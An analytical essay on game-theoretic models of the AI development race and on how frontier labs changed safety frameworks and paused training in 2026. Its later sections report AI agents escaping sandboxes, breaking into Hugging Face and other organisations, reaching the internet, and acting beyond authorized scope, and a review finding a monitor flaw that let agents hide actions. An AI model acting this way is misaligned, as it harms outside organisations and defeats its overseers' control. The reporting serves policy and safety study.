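Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has an ability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The first to finish is the team with the highest score on

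**ability − safety.**

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have abilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3. The weaker team would then cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and win, because a nearly 30% chance of success is better than the zero it gets if its rival wins. The stronger team can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.6, the most the weaker team could reach with no precautions. The stronger team then wins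 the race, but its chance of causing a disaster is 80%.

In general, when everyone knows the size of the lead, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to the lead divided by enmity (e), up to 1. If enmity fell to 0.5, the leader in the example could double its safety level to 0.4. Aschenbrenner wants a long American lead for a similar reason, since he would use part of it to slow down.

If the teams know nobody's ability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. With n teams, it is

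**μ / (n × e),**

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, a μ of 1 and full enmity, safety is 0.5. A third team lowers it to 0.33. If there are two teams and enmity halves, safety rises to 1 and the danger disappears. A larger μ also helps, because when teams differ a lot in ability, cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In the example with full enmity, the abilities of two teams differ by one third on average, so if the teams know each other's abilities, the winner's safety averages 0.33 instead of 0.5. Teams that know they are close give up almost all their precautions, and the extra care in one-sided races doesn't make up for it. But each team in this model chooses only once and can't respond to the others. Knowledge has a different effect in models where teams can respond.

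### Careful and careless developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers imitate whoever is earning the most. Two developers at a time go through a fixed number of steps, collecting a small benefit each round and a large prize at the end. Safe developers bear a cost every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and move at a speed s above 1, but with probability p a setback wipes out their earnings. If others catch them cutting corners, they also earn nothing that round.

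In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Count each developer's earnings per round as a share of what the prize is worth per round at speed 1. Two safe developers earn ½ each. Two unsafe ones reach the prize sooner, so they earn s/2 each, multiplied by the chance 1 − p of avoiding a setback. The developers are therefore better off if both are safe when

**p > 1 − 1/s.**

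This doesn't mean that they will be safe, because an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize. Add up what each kind of developer earns against one safe and one unsafe opponent. The safe one earns ½ + 0, and the unsafe one earns (1 − p)(s + s/2). Safe conduct spreads only if the first sum is larger, which requires

**p > 1 − 1/(3s).**

If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers become careful on their own. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off acting safely, but imitation leads them to act unsafely, so regulation would help. Below 33%, they gain more from getting the prize early than they lose from setbacks, so enforcing safety would make them worse off. With more developers in the race, the middle range expands until safety never spreads by itself, because a larger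 group is more likely to contain one careless developer who wins.

Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' own average earnings, which excludes harm to bystanders. The case against intervening in the low-risk range is therefore much weaker for a technology that could hurt people outside the race.

In a long race, the benefits of each round outweigh the distant prize, and developers do well if they always act safely or if they start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. If the risk of a setback is low, developers can be more careful than is good for them, in which case Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking.

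Military adoption of ordinary software resembles the long race more than the short one, because a planning tool is useful every month and the competition has no end point. This gives some support to Hegseth's complaint about excessive caution where tools rarely do serious harm, but not where their mistakes can kill people or start a confrontation, because others bear most of those losses.

### When rivals can respond

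In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that react to each other and can choose any speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at any moment. They assume that a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed g of less than 1.

There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any time. The hazard is the rate at which this disaster occurs if it hasn't already, and it can increase with the distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't immediately make existing capability safe, but it allows time for safety to catch up.

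Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh compared two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, two level firms advance together along the safety threshold, and a firm that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the results are:

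| Hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The term 1 − g is the extra speed that racing provides. When both firms race, each gains α from its own extra progress but loses β to its rival's. If the hazard is smaller than this net gain, even two firms that trusted each other completely would race. Above this first cutoff, both would prefer pacing. But if a firm's rival will race no matter what, slowing down doesn't reduce the firm's loss to that rival, so it weighs the hazard against the full α.

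As an invented example, suppose that α is 40% a year, β is 30%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 20% a year. At a hazard of 10%, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. If safety advanced three-quarters as fast as a racing firm, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 10%. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, in addition to its direct benefits.

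If capability starts far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even when pacing is an equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a delay of L years, a cheating firm can race for L years before the other responds and gain a lead that the other can never close. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if L is short enough. With the invented numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of 3.3 years if the hazard is 10% a year, about eight months if it is 6%, and four months if it is 5.5%.

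Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so it is realistic to assume that rivals learn of an advance weeks or months late. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay, and Amodei proposed such evaluators in September 2026. Knowing about a rival's progress helps in their model, unlike in the 2016 model, because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating.

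Knowing what a rival is doing doesn't always help, even when firms can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first.

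Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. In a simplified version of the model, the country that deploys first gets a prize V and the country that comes second gets almost nothing. Both bear the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so the advantage of deploying first is about V, however large that loss is.

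The loss cancels out only if holding back doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. In Tan's game, the rival is already speeding up and will deploy anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can get its rival to slow down too, which reduces the danger for both. Tan discusses earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if countries choose it before the race begins and the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The models are mathematically compatible, but they differ in whether they assume rivals respond to restraint, which is a question about real companies and governments.

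### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to calculate how much faster companies develop AI when they race. He modelled a takeoff, the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. They use 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

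| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The companies go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. First, a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win commercial leadership. Second, each company's speed endangers all three, but the company considers only its own potential losses.

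Gan measured these forces by asking how much safer a month of delay must make things before a company accepts it. With N companies, the required reduction in cumulative hazard is

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π.**

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values, the required reduction is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

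In Gan's model, the contest and each company's failure to consider all the danger it adds make each other worse, so it doesn't make much sense to give either most of the blame. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule brings. If he first makes each company consider all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, so removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share is therefore 65%, but it falls to 44% when he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

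One company's restraint achieves little in this model because its rivals can still cause a catastrophe. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves.

Audits without a speed limit also leave most of the danger in place. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also set their speed, the chance would fall to 4%. Without a speed limit, the companies would put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits from September 2026, won't slow the race. But more safety work would still be very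 valuable, since by his numbers it would prevent a catastrophe in about one case in five.

According to Gan, if companies published every research finding immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. He adds that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. For a country worried about China, the risk of helping foreign rivals is probably enough to rule out immediate publication.

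All of these figures describe an assumed scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows what a common rule would change if competition produced an 18-month takeoff, but not whether competition would produce one. The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend heavily on how quickly Gan assumes safety research reduces the danger.

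The assumptions aren't always compatible. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes companies choose the 50% share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't conditional on a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than his 75%, but they are still a reason to treat it as an extreme case. The ideal common rule is also extreme, because its research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt.

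The models give more consistent results on the effect of adding competitors. In Gan's main calculation, two companies spend 11% on capability research and take 28 months, while four spend 95% and take less than 15. According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. A decade earlier, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found more danger with more teams. Gan also finds that companies can slow down as more join if each new company brings its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, although the total danger still rose in every case he calculated.

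### An experiment with people

The equilibria above assume that players calculate well or copy those who do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them as rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one a step and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately, for instance 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose all the points they had earned in the game.

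The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who always chose unsafe development faced the full risk, and those who did so half the time faced half of it.

People didn't play more safely at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it didn't differ clearly from the others in the analysis of later rounds.

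The clearest other pattern was that people responded to their rival's choices. Other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. People who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, which Fernández Domingos and Han attribute to fear of falling behind.

The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out how the person had played in the first round. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimate instead linked a bigger lead to more unsafe play.

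The rules provide another explanation. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone certain to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe choices at no risk. Players who lagged behind may have made unsafe choices for this reason rather than from fear of losing.

Every group also faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without a rival. Its participants were members of the public playing a short game for small sums, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. Company boards and defence ministries have lawyers, reputations and much more time to think. The tendency to match a rival's last move is probably the most useful finding, because it fits what researchers have seen in many other repeated games.

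### Does safety cost speed?

In most of these models, safety slows developers down because the researchers assumed it does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman subtracted safety from ability, and Han and colleagues gave careless developers a higher speed. Tan calls this slowdown an "alignment tax".

The assumption takes a different form in the two models with a common pace, where slower development is itself the precaution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms give up nothing to do safety research, and in Gan's, companies can do more of it by diverting computing power from serving customers. The results concern whether to build more capable systems more slowly, so they have little bearing on whether to test a finished model for another week.

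The assumption fits release tests less well than it fits security measures that interrupt research. The known outside tests since 2025 have taken at most four weeks, and developers can keep working on the next model during them.

Even a small delay could matter a lot if the winner takes everything. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, when cutting corners makes a developer only 5% faster, everyone is better off being safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 5%, but safe conduct spreads only once that risk exceeds 68%. Lowering the cost of safety hardly helps, because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize.

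Delay matters less in Gan's contest, where a head start improves a company's chances without guaranteeing victory. Three evenly matched companies each have a 33.3% chance of winning the prize. If one arrives four weeks late because it waited for a test, its chance falls to about 31.8%. That drop of 1.5 percentage points is a meaningful financial loss for a large company, but it does not mean that a cautious company will lose the race.

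Today's market looks more like Gan's contest, as the Pentagon's switch from Claude to other models on Maven suggests. A lost lead would be much harder to regain if AI began improving itself as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects. How much a few weeks matter therefore depends mostly on how likely such rapid self-improvement is.

Precautions can also save time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the possibility that unsafe conduct lengthens the race, for instance because people lose trust in the technology. If a check takes one week and an accident would stop work for two months, the check saves time on average when it prevents such an accident in more than about one case in nine. Nobody has good data on how often checks do this, which leaves a gap in the arguments both for and against them.

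### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that many people who favour racing assume the wrong payoffs when they treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work.

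They first set out the payoffs as they think racers see them, then revised two of them. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| What you and your rival do | Your payoff, according to racers | Your payoff, revised |
|---|---|---|
| You race, your rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| You hold back, your rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lowered the value of both sides racing because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including losing control of AI and a preventive war by a country that fears its rival is about to gain permanent superiority. They lowered the value of racing alone because the winner may not gain permanent superiority. Rivals could stay close behind by stealing the leader's models or copying them through distillation, or they could sabotage the leader's data centres.

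Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. In their revised table, a government does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and still does better by racing if its rival races. A cautious government that looked only at these numbers would race, because racing never leaves it worse off than holding back.

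That changes only if holding back together is better than racing alone. They argue that it is, since cooperation brings benefits of its own. Suppose those benefits raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4. If p is the probability that your rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one half. The choice then depends on how much each side trusts the other to hold back, much like in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

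Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both sides race could fall below 0, and each side would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced. But this holds only if one side's restraint makes extinction noticeably less likely, and in Gan's model, one of three companies holding back removed only about a quarter of the avoidable risk.

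Advocates of racing argue that if China is going to race anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the United States does, so American racing adds only a little danger while greatly reducing the chance that China ends up dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country can't be certain its rival will race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to do so, because each side takes the other's speed as proof that restraint is impossible. In 2025 they saw no real AGI race between governments, pointing to relatively low state investment and the many models that companies still published openly. They don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will.

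The point about provoking rivals is plausible, and the experiment's participants did match each other's unsafe moves. But it applies better to governments' intentions than to their abilities. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and may already be going about as fast as they can, so American restraint or racing might do little to change their pace. In that case, how much restraint sets the United States back depends on the size of its lead. If Chinese models are six months behind, a four-week halt in development uses up about 15% of the lead.

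The two sides also disagree about where safety knowledge comes from. Supporters of racing say that researchers need the most capable models to learn how to control them, so slowing development would slow safety research as well. If they are right, Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold wouldn't keep rising steadily during a pause, and pausing would help less than their model implies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Both effects are probably real, since researchers need both access to a new model and enough time with it to find out how it fails.

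## Do developers hold back when rivals do not?

Developers sometimes hold back when rivals do not, though usually after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training, and in September OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for 11 days while its competitors continued. By then, both companies had rewritten their safety frameworks so that some of their promises depended on what rivals did.

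### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI changed its rules first, in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High model makes existing threats much worse, for instance by helping a beginner make a known biological weapon, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

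The clause on rivals covers the case where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability, but only if:

- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
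- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

OpenAI's reason was that a rival's careless release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk. For example, if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, ChatGPT's refusals will inconvenience chemists with legitimate questions but stop few people who want to poison others.

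Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It is narrower than a general licence to match the competition, because OpenAI can't let its safeguards fall below those of the rival that triggered it. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, though none could use the clause to become the least careful itself.

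The condition about overall risk also restricts developers less than it appears to. Suppose one careless release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 2%, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each could reasonably call its own addition small, but together they would add as much risk as the original release.

The same framework has a much stricter rule for Critical models. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate for that level. But OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it controls how long the halt lasts.

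### Anthropic's narrower pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause rather than train or deploy a model without the required safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards for each level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, ended that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called this version the policy's most significant update yet.

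Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

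This version of the racing argument is much more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. A company that stopped for two years would probably lose its best researchers and its customers, but it would keep both if it stopped for two weeks. Anthropic may have found its old pledge hard to keep because it had no time limit. A promise to pause for, say, a month would have answered the objection.

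The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, and to make an effort in a third:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
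| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction at least matches theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

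"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In version 3.0, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year, so a model could be very good at breaking into computers without triggering either commitment to delay.

Anthropic made no promise to delay if competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the case people worry about in a race. This case becomes more likely as the field grows, because a single careless competitor is enough. If Anthropic had four competitors with highly capable models, and each had an independent 80% chance of making a good safety argument, the chance that all four would succeed is only 41%.

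Anthropic has since softened the change a little. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company might pause in other situations too, which Anthropic described as mostly a clarification. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of the listed situations applied. Outsiders can't check whether a company has strongly considered a pause, though they can check whether it has paused.

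The July revision also clarified that the threshold for automated research is not crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but AI could be doing most of the research before the rule applies.

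Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and aims to have outside experts review it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and can disagree with the company publicly, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because of competition. Many outsiders who followed the change closely concluded that the company had broken its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a living document. It did change the rule openly, which is better than ignoring it, but a promise to pause is meant to hold even when competition makes pausing difficult.

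Six weeks after version 3.0 of its rules took effect, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although no rule required it to. A written framework is evidently a poor guide to how a company will behave, since the company may be more or less cautious than the framework requires.

### What stopped in 2026

The main interruptions of 2026 were these:

| Company | What stopped | Cause | How long | Resumed? |
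|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | Apparently, by the end of August |
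| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | A model in training got onto the internet | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | Open-ended | Not by mid-November |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. A model learning to act as an agent practises with real software tools, so it has the most opportunity to break out of its test environment during this stage.

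On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which linked its new precautions to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The same day, Axios reported the two-week halt in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The halt applied to reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the larger run stayed on hold until 28 August.

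OpenAI's rule about halting development at the Critical level gave the company a reason to stop, so its framework probably had some effect here. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting that framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model became Critical, so the rewrite was not a surprise. Even so, the company was revising its strictest rule just as that rule was about to apply for the first time.

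On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) for several weeks. This was a narrower stop than OpenAI's because the rest of Anthropic's training could continue.

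OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error in the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, rather than only the run in question. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

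The company spent some of that time having its own agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from their sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the fix as building an "offline world", in which models train without a live connection.

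One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a good deal of web software uses. It could have let an attacker run code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was a security problem, and hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI alerted them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore helped people who had nothing to do with OpenAI.

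It is less certain that the repairs were complete. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

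With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI held back a product instead of stopping research. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed that the model sometimes acted outside its authorized scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still included the model among those the company had held back.

Some of these stops do not show a company holding back alone. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowed at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. OpenAI's September pause is much better evidence of a company holding back while a rival does not. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the pause began, and OpenAI stayed paused for another nine days.

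OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July. A company in that position has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. After an incident, stopping can be better for the company than continuing, although people who make the racing argument usually treat caution as a sacrifice a company makes for everyone else.

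### What the pauses cost

Assuming that a company makes no progress during a pause gives a rough upper limit on how far the pause sets it back. Epoch AI's index of model capability has been rising by about 14 points a year at the frontier, or 0.04 points a day.

| Interruption at OpenAI | Days | Index points lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt | 14 | 0.5 |
| Hold on the largest run | Up to 39 | 1.5 |
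| September pause | 11 | 0.4 |

The 39 days run from 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, to 28 August, though the hold may well have started later. The two-week halt probably fell within the same period, so adding the rows would probably count those days twice. Even 50 days without progress would have meant a loss of about 1.9 points, well within the five-point uncertainty that Epoch gives for a single model's score.

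Time matters more than points in a race against China. If the best Chinese models are four months behind on this index, 50 lost days would use up about 40% of the lead, and the 25 days of the two shorter pauses about 20%. These figures hold only if Chinese developers lost no time themselves and all work at OpenAI stopped, but some work continued in August.

A pause can also delay a company by less time than the pause lasts. Chips that the company has ordered keep arriving while it waits, so it returns to work with more computing power. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, research capacity doubles every year because of this growth. By his equations, a two-week halt at the start would delay the end of the takeoff by only about five days, while a halt just before the end would delay it by the full two weeks. Pausing early therefore loses less time, provided that the new chips arrive and the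 people who plan how to use them keep working during the pause.

Each day of the September pause may have set OpenAI back unusually far, because the pause covered internal use of the models as well as training. OpenAI's researchers rely on those models to write code and run experiments, so even work unrelated to training would have slowed.

The new monitoring could slow research more than the pauses. Constantin estimated that it requires about 20% more computing. If this applied to all of OpenAI's research, the same chips would do about 17% less work. Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, progress would slow by about 9%, and a year's work would take roughly 13 months. If progress were proportional to computing power, the same work would take more than 14 months.

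Monitoring would therefore delay OpenAI by roughly five to ten weeks every year, while its pauses in 2026 delayed it by at most about seven weeks. This is some of the best evidence that safety slows development. But the figure for monitoring may apply to only part of the company's work, and monitoring software usually needs fewer resources as engineers improve it.

But going without monitoring can also disrupt a developer's work. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors switched on, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies tend to get good results when they test monitors on an incident they already know about. Still, 30 hours is ample time to stop the agents, and doing so could have spared OpenAI much of the disruption that followed.

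So weak safeguards slowed OpenAI in 2026, and strong ones will slow it from now on. On the figures above, the monitors would have to prevent one or two months of stoppages a year to make up for the time they take. Whether they do depends on how often such incidents would otherwise happen. The monitors can be justified even if they slow OpenAI overall, because most of the damage from a break-in falls on someone else.

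### Did OpenAI fall behind?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, shortly after its summer pauses, and the model ranked first on Epoch's index with a score of 167. The score is weak evidence that the pauses did not slow OpenAI down. Signs that Astra might be Critical were one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing, so the model probably had most of its abilities before the pauses began. Any effect of holding the run until 28 August would appear in later models.

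Rankings changed quickly on another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 7 September Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were level at 53 points, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic had also paused some of its training in the summer, so the comparison doesn't show a company that kept training overtaking one that paused. Opus 5.5 also probably owes most of its abilities to work done before the pause.

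The clearest commercial loss came from OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to have the model on sale in October but still hadn't released it by mid-November, while Anthropic had a newer model than any OpenAI was offering at that level. We can't tell how much better GPT-6.1 would have been, and selling companies an agent that goes beyond its instructions wouldn't have helped OpenAI much.

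Measuring how much the pauses delayed OpenAI would require knowing what it would have built without them. Comparing models released in the first half of 2027 will be more useful than any evidence from September, but by then a new chip shipment or a clever idea at a rival could easily hide a delay of a few weeks.

### Attempts to slow down together

If a company fears losing ground by pausing alone, the obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down at once. Several people called for this in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, such as ways to check what others are doing. This is a more modest request than an immediate halt.

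On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. It made no such commitment on pace, which fits the position it took in February.

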